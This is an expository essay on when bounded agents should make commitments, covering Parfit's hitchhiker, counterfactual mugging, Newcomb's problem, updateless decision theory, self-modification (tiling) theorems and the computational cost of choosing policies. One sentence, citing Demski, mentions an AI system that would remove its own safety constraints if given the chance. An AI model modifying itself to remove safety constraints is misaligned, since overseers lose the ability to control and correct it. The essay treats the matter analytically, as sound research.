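# When should a bounded agent make its commitments? Committing at the start, on recognition, or retroactively

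## What precommitment is, and three times at which it can be made

A precommitment fixes in advance what an agent will do, so that the agent does not make the choice again later. The classic case is Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to them. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) lists the mast alongside more everyday devices, such as a public promise or money in escrow that is released only on certain conditions. It also mentions that an agent with access to its own decision procedure could rewrite it, an option few humans have.

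An agent with unlimited computing power could settle all such matters at its creation. A *bounded agent* has limited time, computing power and knowledge, so it cannot work out everything its beliefs imply or examine every situation it might meet. It therefore has to decide when to make its commitments as well as which ones are worth making.

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines a modern Ulysses who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. He knows that his friends will call him in and that by then he will want to join them. Under the definition Verbeek takes from the social theorist Jon Elster, Ulysses commits himself only if he removes options beforehand, for instance by taking another route. Verbeek thinks this leaves out the ordinary case, in which Ulysses decides to go home and the decision itself gives him a reason to walk on, even though he could still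 go into the bar. If he is right, a commitment can bind an agent by giving it a reason to act, without removing any of its options.

### Expected utility, policies and two theories of choice

Decision theorists use a number, called a *utility*, to represent how much an agent values each possible outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes the action. For example, a bet with an even chance of 100 units of utility or none has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 (Topper 2020, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*).

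An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, and don't if it is blue". Usually, an agent will act the same way whether it picks the best policy by its prior or waits to observe and then picks the best action by its updated probabilities. The two methods can lead to different actions when there is a *predictor*, another party that forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast.

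Two theories dominate the academic debate about how to choose an action. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. The agent imagines taking each action while holding fixed everything the action does not cause, including the entire past.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the news of each would be. The agent treats its own action as evidence and asks what the world is probably like, given that it acts this way.

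Evidential and causal decision theory both have the agent evaluate its actions after it has made its observations. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write the evidential expected utility as E[U | D, Obs], which conditions on the decision and the observations. They write the causal version as E[U | do(D), Obs], where "do" marks an outside intervention that sets the decision independently of its usual causes. An agent that chooses by its prior would instead maximise the expected utility of its whole decision rule, so Obs drops out of the formula. This change reverses the answer in the cases that follow.

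### A ride out of the desert and a toss of a coin

The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), you are dying in the desert when a driver offers you a ride to the city if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot make you pay once you are there, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she leaves you behind, you lose the equivalent of $1,000,000.

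Suppose she is equally accurate with honest and dishonest passengers. In the desert, someone who really will pay then expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who falsely promises to pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

At the cash machine, however, a CDT agent reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent already knows that it is in the city, so paying would give it no further evidence of rescue and would leave it $1,000 poorer. Both keep the money. In the desert, both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves. Either agent would gladly have accepted a binding commitment to pay if somebody had offered one.

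This is *dynamic inconsistency*, preferring one plan beforehand and another when the time comes to carry it out. It often comes from a change in tastes. Verbeek's Ulysses expects his tastes to shift as he nears the bar, and people who set an early alarm and then switch it off value an hour's sleep differently at midnight and at six. The hitchhiker, however, values her life and her $1,000 exactly as she did in the desert. Her preferred plan changes because she now knows she has been rescued.

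Writers disagree about whether that counts against the two theories. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly mad, so threats stop working on him and the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational but that what the man did under its influence was still irrational. On that view, the hitchhiker should want to become someone who pays, even though paying could still be a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares hold instead that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had precommitted.

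The disagreement has practical consequences, though it can look like one about words because everyone involved wants the hitchhiker out of the desert. If she reaches the cash machine without having taken a drug, signed a contract or made a vow, the principle that Yudkowsky and Soares defend gives her a reason to pay, but Parfit's verdict on the drug does not.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduces a harder case. Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and tells you the coin came up tails.

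Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying only loses $100. CDT and EDT agents who have seen the coin refuse, for much the same reasons as at the cash machine. Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she failed to pay, but Nesov rules this out by having you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that there is no parallel world in which it fell the other way. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has already had her ride when she pays, the person Omega asks never receives anything.

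The figure of $4,950 also depends on the prior more than it seems to. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter called Caspian proposed "No-mega", an equally honest predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. Let *p* be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. The policy of paying is then worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing 10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Whether a commitment is good depends on what else the agent thought it might encounter, and therefore on when it does the calculation.

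Commitment can also help when there is no predictor. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver most prefers to go straight while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and least prefers a crash. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other's best response is to swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. It therefore helps to commit first in Chicken, whereas in the desert case you only need to have committed by the time the driver looks at your face.

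### At creation, on recognition, or at the cash machine

*Upfront commitment* means choosing a whole policy at the agent's creation, before any observation. Such an agent's policy includes the entry "if a driver rescues me on the understanding that I will pay, pay". She gets her ride, and when she reaches the cash machine she has already decided to pay. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the best-known theory in which agents choose by their prior in this way.

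*Commitment on recognition* means binding oneself from now on, at the moment one sees that a commitment would pay. This agent comes into the world with no view about drivers. When she sees the desert ahead, or at the latest when the car pulls up, she works out that she will be tempted to keep the money and that the temptation could kill her, and she binds herself to pay. The driver finds an honest passenger. If the thought first strikes her at the cash machine, however, it comes too late to earn her anything, and she keeps her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the CDT agent in just these terms: given the chance, it would rewrite itself to handle future dilemmas differently while carrying on as before in any that had already begun. (Its rewritten successor goes by the name of Son-of-CDT.)

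*Retroactive commitment* means acting as one would earlier have committed to act, though one made no such commitment. This agent may have crossed the desert without thinking about decision theory. At the cash machine she asks what she would have bound herself to do had she considered it in time, and she pays. This can help her even though the ride is over, because the driver was trying to forecast what she would do in the city, and a person who reasons like this in the city was already such a person in the desert. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same agent in a related problem, where a predictor leaves $1,000,000 in plain view only for people it predicts will, on seeing it, leave a further $1,000 untouched. They point out that an agent that has precommitted to nothing, but realises it would have liked to and acts accordingly, will do exactly as well as one that was bound. If the predictor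 is right 99% of the time, such an agent can expect $990,010, compared with $11,000 for an agent that takes everything it sees.

So all three agents can get out of the desert, and the agent who commits on recognition needs only a little foresight to do it. They act differently in the counterfactual mugging. An agent who commits upfront hands over the $100 if her policy weighed Omega's game at its prior value, and an agent who commits retroactively also pays. An agent who commits on recognition refuses, because she recognises the value of paying only after the coin has landed. She may well resolve to pay the next time she meets an Omega, before it tosses the coin.

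An agent can also combine these timings. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay about ideas from the online forum LessWrong, proposes a "great commitment", a single resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, with the details left for later. The essay's hitchhiker stands at the cash machine wishing she could keep her money, works out that she would have committed to paying, and pays, relieved that she made the resolution before she went into the desert. She made it on recognition, but she fills in its content retroactively. She only had to foresee that problems of this general kind exist, which is much easier than foreseeing the driver. The essay leaves open exactly what counts as "good to have precommitted to", and deciding that is now most of the difficulty.

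### Two reasons for putting a commitment off

The simplest reason not to settle everything at the start is that thinking takes effort. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that precommitment requires foresight and planning and can use up resources. An agent that prepared in detail for every conceivable driver and every conceivable Omega would put most of its effort into meetings that never happen. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, says that people cope by making partial plans. Someone might decide in March to attend a conference in June but not choose sessions until she is there. Verbeek also sees the same limits as a reason to settle important things early, while there is time, because people reason badly in a hurry.

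A different reason is that an agent often has better information later. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models decisions in which information improves stage by stage while options expire. At each stage, some options will still be available at the next. Let δ be what the agent expects to gain by choosing among those options after the next piece of information arrives rather than before, and let *c* be an upper limit on what it loses by putting any one of them off. If *c* is no greater than δ, the agent can limit its present choice to the options that are about to expire (one of which is to end the stage) without losing anything.

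Liu and colleagues' main example is a business that reviews its orders on Mondays and Thursdays. A cheap supplier closes before the new demand forecast comes in, and a more expensive one stays open. The business should settle its order with the cheap supplier now and wait for the forecast before settling the other. When Liu and colleagues added a surcharge on late orders from the more expensive supplier, waiting remained best up to a surcharge of about 0.54 per unit. Above that, ordering early was better in some situations.

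The trade-off between δ and *c* doesn't include the effort of computation, so even a business with infinitely fast computers would do well to wait for Thursday. Nobody in the model predicts what the business will do either, so the extra information can only help. When a predictor is involved, accurate and relevant information can hurt. For example, learning that the coin came up tails is what stops the agent from paying.

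The two reasons are easy to confuse, but the difference between them matters. Suppose an agent never thought about Omega because meeting it seemed too unlikely to be worth an hour of her time. That fairly excuses her for having no commitment ready, but it doesn't justify letting the tails result count once she does think about it, since she can still ask which policy was best before the toss and answer from what she knew then. Suppose instead that she has since learned that the world is full of No-megas. That bears on which policy was good in the first place, and it is much less obvious that she should set it aside.

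Some cases do not fit neatly into either of the two. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, such as a digit of pi that one has not computed. An agent that computes the digit has both done some thinking and learned something. *Unawareness* is failing to conceive of a possibility at all, as opposed to giving it a low probability. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay on how committed agents should respond when they become aware of more, starts from the premise that bounded agents are prone to unawareness. An agent who has never conceived of a predictor cannot have put off thinking about predictors to save time.

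## The case for choosing a whole policy at the start

An agent with no limit on its computing power could list every policy open to it at its creation and work out the expected utility of each. For a policy π, that is:

EU(π) = Σ P(outcome | π) × U(outcome)

P is the prior, and the best policy is the one with the largest total. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation in this form and notes that an algorithm that remembers its best policy can look up what to do and never has to calculate another expected utility.

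Judged by that prior, no agent that decides afresh at each step can do better. What such an agent would do after each possible observation is itself a policy. The first agent already had that policy among its options, so its value can't exceed that of the policy the first agent chose. (If the agent sometimes randomises, the options must include policies that randomise.) The proof assumes that outcomes depend only on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches its decisions. For example, if there were a prize for deciding at the last minute, an agent following a policy would miss out on it even if it behaved in exactly the same way as an agent that won.

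Often the agent that decides afresh does equally well. Suppose that each observation *o* is as likely under one policy as under another, and that what happens after *o* depends only on the action the agent takes there. The total then splits into a separate term for each observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(*o*) × E[U | *o*, π(*o*)]

The agent can maximise the whole sum by picking the best action in each term separately. P(*o*) is a fixed positive number, so it doesn't affect which action is best. An agent that waits, observes and then chooses is solving the same small problems one at a time. For example, a person can look at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella, and doesn't need to choose a policy beforehand.

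The terms are no longer independent when somebody responds to the policy. In the hitchhiker's case, the policy changes the probability of each observation. A passenger who will pay reaches the city with probability 0.99, and one who won't reaches it with probability 0.01. In the counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair whatever you do, but what you receive after heads depends on your policy for tails. Someone who decides only after seeing the coin maximizes one term and ignores the effect on the other.

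An agent is *updateless* if it keeps choosing by its prior even after observations that favour another action. It can still use evidence. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) imagine a predictor, Omega, whose coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin a few times for you to watch, then once for real. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it pays you $100 if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. If Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever you saw. The updateless agent uses the evidence in the first version because Omega's forecast also depends on it.

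### Updateless decision theory

The main formal statement of the position is Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory input and returns a string Y. He treats the world as a program that runs S, possibly in several places. If a predictor forecasts the AI by running a copy of S, then S's choice of Y in response to X also determines what the predictor finds. For each possible Y, S calculates the probabilities of different world histories, uses them to work out the expected utility, and returns the Y with the highest.

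Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a short program in which heads is the unlucky side. An AI that has just been told "heads" still gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. If Omega is reliable, giving the money therefore comes out ahead by $4,950, the same as in Nesov's version.

In another of Dai's examples, which has no predictor, choosing a whole policy at the start produces ordinary learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. That fraction starts at 5/10, moves to 4/9 after one red ball and to 3/8 after two, and drops to 0 once no red balls remain. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same numbers.

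A flaw in Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, is a good argument for choosing a *whole* policy. The algorithm used the prior but picked only one action at a time, the best response to its current input. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must press a red or a green button, has its memory of the press wiped, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it gives probability *q* to its other self pressing green, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). An agent that puts *q* below a third presses red, and it may do so both times. In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent compares complete policies, and this version, UDT 1.1, chooses green both times.

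Neither version requires the agent to do its calculations when it is created. A comment under Dai's post suggests that the algorithm should imagine the table its creator would have written with enough time and computing power, listing the best output for every input, and return the entry for the input it has received. An agent with unlimited computing power gets the same result whether it fills in the table at the start or works out a single entry when it needs one, because the prior and the utilities are the same both times. This is why Demski and colleagues can describe an updateless agent as having no need for commitments.

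### Binding oneself before the problem is known

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage similarly suggested that a person could be seen as having a single decision to make, how to live, though he thought it ridiculous to attempt this in practice. In his theory, the states of the world don't depend on what the person chooses, so a plan for a whole life would agree with good decisions made along the way.

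Newcomb's problem is the standard case for philosophers who do consider predictors. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor forecast that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A CDT agent takes both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.

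In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that if you learn of the problem before the predictor makes its forecast, you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can. By committing he means what the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne call *binding*, which turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decisions. They concluded that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind itself, and Schwarz has some sympathy with this view.

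In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, you learn about it too late to commit beforehand. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that we should bind ourselves in advance to one-box in any Newcomb problem, even if we have no idea whether we will ever face one. Spohn defends causal decision theory, so his argument supports committing at the start even for someone who accepts that theory.

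Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would *two-box* in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge. People who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think one problem is more far-fetched than the other, so he thinks we can't say which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

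This is a good objection to binding oneself to one-box regardless of what else might happen. It is a weaker objection to the policy formula, which can include both problems in its sum, just as it could include Omega and No-mega. Let *r* be the probability of meeting the Revenge rather than the original, and suppose both predictors are perfect. One-boxing in the original is the better policy if *r* is below about 0.4998. A reader replying to Schwarz thought *r* was far lower in real life, because people constantly trust those they expect to honour it and hardly ever punish them for being trustworthy. That seems right for humans, but an agent at its creation may have very little evidence about which predictors exist.

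### Would the agent want to rewrite itself?

So far the argument has assumed that policies should be judged from the prior. The stability argument is meant to persuade agents that initially reject this assumption. Suppose a CDT agent hears of Nesov's game before Omega has examined the agent. If it doesn't change, it will refuse to pay on tails, so its expected gain is $0. If it rewrites itself into an agent that pays, its expected gain is $4,950, so it should be willing to pay almost that much for the rewrite. An agent that chose its whole policy by the prior already has an expected gain of $4,950 and doesn't need the rewrite.

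In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski turns this into a test for theories of choice. A design for an agent is "no good" in some sense if agents built to it would turn themselves into something else if they could. He says most existing decision theories fail this test. His interest is partly practical, because the designers of an AI system that would remove its own safety constraints have to keep denying it the opportunity.

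The argument falls short of the upfront position because the rewritten agent, Son-of-CDT, behaves as before in dilemmas that have already begun. Once Omega has examined a CDT agent, the agent expects the rewrite to bring only an even chance of losing $100, even if the coin hasn't landed yet. Someone who shares Parfit's view of the drug can also accept that the rewrite is rational but still think that the rewritten agent acts irrationally when it pays.

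It seems obvious that updateless agents should pass the test themselves, but as of March 2025 Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing that they do. Their paper offers several such theorems as mathematical sketches. Researchers say that a property of agents *tiles* if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so the property repeats like a pattern of tiles across a floor.

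The easiest theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent, if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "policy fairness". They divide actions into ordinary ones and self-modifying ones, which force the agent to respond in some fixed way to some other observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, they construct one without it that produces the same outward behaviour. If the first policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the second has the robot pretend to use the iron and then behave as the rewired robot would. Under policy fairness, the two policies are worth the same.

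The argument about the agent's list of policies also relied on the assumption of policy fairness. This assumption doesn't exclude Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon responds to what people would do, not how they think.

Demski and colleagues rightly find this theorem unsatisfying. The agent picks every action in one huge calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises. They turn to UDT 1.0, which settles one response at a time. They prove that it too has no strict preference for self-modification, provided that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions at least as good individually. This assumption rules out the trap with the red and green buttons, but it comes close to assuming what they want to prove, and they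 call it "bold and unjustifiable".

Their most ambitious theorem replaces that assumption with five more detailed ones. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation and can't set off further modifications. The agent must value modifying itself exactly as much as only pretending to, given that its policy already contained the response the modification would force. It must be certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule will pick. A coordination condition ensures that the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair of choices. Finally, the agent must expect to do at least as well by letting its own calculation pick the later action as by fixing the best such action now. Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent again sees no strict gain in modifying itself.

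The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, relaxes it. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. This bound follows easily from the original proof, which uses the assumption only once. The manuscript also claims that for some learning agents the error averages out to zero over time, but this claim needs many more conditions, and it would be unwise to rely on it yet.

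The theorems give the stability argument some support, because they show that an updateless agent can be stable where a CDT agent would rewrite itself. They don't yet cover an agent that has to estimate its own future reasoning with limited computing power.

### A good policy and a rational act

Many philosophers would accept the formula, and even the theorems, but deny that they tell anyone how to act. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. He thinks it is rational to take both, because that guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, but he agrees that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. On this view, an act can be rational without making the agent the sort of person who gets rich.

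In *Coherent Care*, Demski attributes a more conciliatory view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and finds similar ones in Will MacAskill and Cole Wyeth. On this view, updateless theories are about which policy is best and CDT and EDT are about which act is best, so the two sides have answered different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also avoids the dispute, by leaving decision theory unchanged and treating paying Omega as something like cooperating with your past self.

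A plan can be best even when none of its steps is the best thing to do at the time. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains how, using a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected you to one-box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. You are almost certain that the predictor is right.

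| Your plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal planner holds the prediction fixed and compares plans. Whatever was predicted, "two boxes, bet the predictor was wrong" beats "one box, bet it was right", and "one box, bet it was wrong" beats "two boxes, bet it was right". Any acceptable plan therefore seems to include a bet that the predictor was wrong. Yet once you have chosen your boxes, you should bet that it was right, even though your preferences haven't changed and you have learned nothing relevant since making the plan. Schwarz's explanation is that the planner assumes control over both choices, whereas a person at either stage controls only one and should treat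 the other as somebody else's.

That is a serious reason to doubt that plans have authority over acts. But the case is awkward to use against the upfront position, because the policy formula takes into account what the predictor will probably have expected of someone with each policy, instead of holding the prediction fixed. Under that formula, "one box, bet it was right" ranks first, at about $125. The version of CDT that Schwarz favours arrives at the same two choices step by step, while the causal planner who tries to choose everything at once ends up undecided, with an expected $75. The advantage comes from taking into account how others respond to the plan, not from the mere fact of choosing a whole plan early.

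Demski rejects the compromise between policies and acts. He thinks that a description such as "you see that the large box is empty; what now?" leaves out part of the problem, because it doesn't explain how the agent got there. He would rather define a decision problem as a setup in which we can test any way of deciding. In his version of the transparent boxes, an agent who would leave the small box even on finding the large one empty will find the large one full. An agent who would take the small box in that case finds the large one empty and gets only the small sum. If we compare ways of deciding by their average results over the whole problem, leaving the small box is better.

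Whether that settles the matter depends on what beliefs the agent may have when it chooses. Demski considers a rule under which a predictor may imagine the agent seeing something that never really happens, and under that rule updateless agents do best. A stricter rule, which requires the imagined agent to know that it might be imaginary, favours agents who update. He thinks each rule gets something right. He also allows that an agent may reasonably refuse Omega if it cares specifically about how things go in the real world, since learning how the coin fell then tells it something about what it values. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out this part.

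Demski also concedes that an updateless agent needs a prior. CDT and EDT can be applied to whatever an agent believes now, but the policy formula requires the probabilities the agent started with. He considers this a real drawback, though a small one if the agent has a sensible prior built in, which a bounded agent may not. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs of an agent that has had no time to think can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made from them would be close to arbitrary.

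## What it would cost to consider every commitment in advance

Even with a sensible prior, an agent who wants to choose a whole policy at the start has to search for one. For example, an agent might live for ten rounds, and in each round learn the answer to a yes/no question and then take one of two actions. She could be in 2 situations after the first answer, 4 after the second and 1,024 after the tenth, for a total of 2,046 over the ten rounds. A policy gives an action for each situation, so there are 2^2046 policies, or about 10^616. A computer that had checked a trillion policies a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^30.

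The finished policy would be easy to store but hard to compute. Each entry takes one bit, so the whole table fits into 256 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text.

### Working backwards, and what a predictor does to it

Ordinary planning avoids the search by starting at the end, a method called *backward induction*. For each situation she might face in the last round, the agent compares the two actions and records the better one and its value. She then moves back a round, where she again only has to compare two actions, because she already knows what she would do next and how well it would turn out. Once she has done this for the first round, she has a complete policy.

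If her earlier actions affect what happens later, she must tell situations apart by those actions as well as by the answers. That gives 699,050 situations, which an ordinary laptop could handle in seconds. Long lives are still a problem, because the number of situations multiplies with every round. Forty rounds allow about 2.2 trillion possible sequences of answers, even before she counts her actions. But the work grows with the number of situations, which is tiny compared with the number of policies.

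The method assumes that the best action in one branch of the future does not depend on what the agent would do in another. A predictor can make this assumption false, as in the counterfactual mugging.

With a single Omega, the agent can simply treat the two branches as one problem and compare paying with refusing. The problem is harder when a predictor responds to many entries in her table at once. Suppose a predictor reads the table before the first round, consults a list of pairs of situations, and pays her $1 for each pair in which she would act differently in the two situations. If the list pairs A with B, B with C, and A with C, she can earn at most $2, because she has only two actions and must take the same one in at least two of the three situations. Her best action in each situation therefore depends on what she would do in the other two.

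Finding the best policy for a long list is a problem computer scientists call maximum cut, and it is *NP-hard*. A method that always solved it in *polynomial time* (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the agent doesn't need the best policy to do reasonably well. If she filled in her table by tossing a coin for each entry, she would collect half the possible payments on average.

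### Players who forget, and leaders who announce

Much of the relevant mathematics concerns games with *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something she knew or did earlier. In one form, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls absentmindedness, she can't tell whether she has been in the same situation before.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that somebody may simulate an agent to predict how it will act, and that the real agent generally won't know what the simulated one saw. If a predictor runs a copy of an agent, the agent in effect makes the same choice twice without knowing which time is which, much as a forgetful agent might.

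In one of their examples, a player may have to choose between left and right twice, and the second time she can't remember the first. She wins 5 if she goes left, then right, and then picks X in a later choice. She wins 1 if she goes right the first time and then picks Y. A player who always gives the same answer can never win the 5, so her best fixed rule is "right, then Y", which wins 1. If she tosses a coin between left and right each time and then picks X, she wins the 5 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25.

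She will find this improvement only if she revises both choices together. If she switches from Y to X but still always goes right, she gets nothing. If she starts tossing the coin but keeps Y, she only becomes less likely to win the 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for games of this kind, it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy reaches a given expected utility, even when the game is at most three moves deep and every decision looks the same to the player. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a result within any chosen margin of the best in time polynomial in the size of the game and the precision required, unless the complexity classes NP and ZPP are equal, which most researchers think they are not. A player who remembers everything can find her best strategy in polynomial time, a result they credit to Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo in 1992. Koller and Megiddo also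 showed that a two-player zero-sum game becomes NP-hard to solve once either player has imperfect recall.

The hardness carries over directly to some predictors. A predictor that ran the agent several times on the same input, and paid it according to the pattern of answers, could implement any game in which every decision looks the same to the agent. Other predictors don't run the agent at all. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine when simulations can replace them. For example, a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is right 75% of the time is equivalent to one that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box.

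In a harder case, Dorothea has to guess whether her twin Theodora will cooperate with her. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. She should expect exactly this of someone who ran three simulations of her, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can match such a dependence exactly only if it is a particular kind of polynomial, but can approximate any continuous dependence as closely as one likes. Their methods don't cover sudden jumps, such as a predictor who pays only people who would cooperate more than half the time.

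There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and most problems involving predictors in the philosophical literature are easy. Newcomb's problem, for example, only requires comparing two actions. Second, the results measure difficulty relative to the size of the whole game tree, which *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin in Extensive-Form Games* describes as the standard setting. An agent doesn't have this tree when it is created, and constructing it can take time exponential in the number of rounds, before the agent even starts to solve the game.

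A *Stackelberg game* models commitment more directly. A leader announces a strategy that she can't take back, and a follower then does whatever is best for himself. The driver in the desert would be such a follower if she could read her passenger perfectly. Omega is less like one, because Nesov gives no indication that paying people serves Omega's interests.

In these games a commitment can matter even if the situation it covers never arises. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, give an example in which the leader commits to an action at one point in the game and the follower, knowing this, avoids that point. The leader never has to take the action, but she would do worse if she hadn't committed to it.

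The leader can sometimes still work backwards, even though this looks like the dependence between branches that ruined backward induction. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) gives a method for games without chance events in which everyone sees all the moves and the leader commits to definite actions. For each point in the game, she lists the endings she could bring about from there. Where she moves, she can choose any ending from any branch. Where another player moves, an ending stays on the list only if, in every other branch, she can threaten him with an ending that is no better for him. The time needed is at most proportional to the number of decision points times the number of endings. If committing at some points lowers her payoff or isn't possible, the bound is multiplied again by the number of endings.

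This takes little computation because a branch that nobody enters affects the rest of the game only through a single number, the lowest payoff the leader could force on the other player there. With chance events, the follower responds to an average over several branches, and the leader must decide how to spread rewards and threats among them. Letchford shows that finding the leader's best commitment then becomes NP-hard. For games in which the players take turns, Bošanský and colleagues found polynomial-time methods that approximate the best commitment as closely as one wants. They also showed that the exact problem becomes easy again if the leader may send the follower signals about what to do. A bounded agent may therefore be able to find a near-best commitment when the other party is a follower with its own interests, but there is no such general guarantee for an agent that a predictor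 simulates.

### Savage's bridges

Savage saw the difficulty in 1954, before anyone had proved these theorems. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that you are in a *small world* if you can always look before you leap, and in a *large world* if you can't cross some bridges before you come to them. Under Savage's theory, people should look before they leap, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage meant the theory only for small worlds.

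His solution was to treat decisions in isolation, within a small world that leaves out most of what might happen. This is sensible advice for choosing a supplier or an umbrella. But someone has to decide what the small world includes, and neither proverb helps with that. When a predictor is involved, the best choice depends on what is included. If the hitchhiker's small world contains only the cash machine, keeping the $1,000 is obviously better. If it also contains the desert and the driver's decision to stop, a policy of paying is better.

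Computer scientists have built something like Savage's small worlds into planning programs. In *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues start from the "universal plan", which specifies a reaction to every possible situation. Such a plan is robust and quick to follow, but it can be very large and take a lot of computation to generate. Their standard algorithm for finding one repeatedly solves a system of equations, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. The number of states itself grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world.

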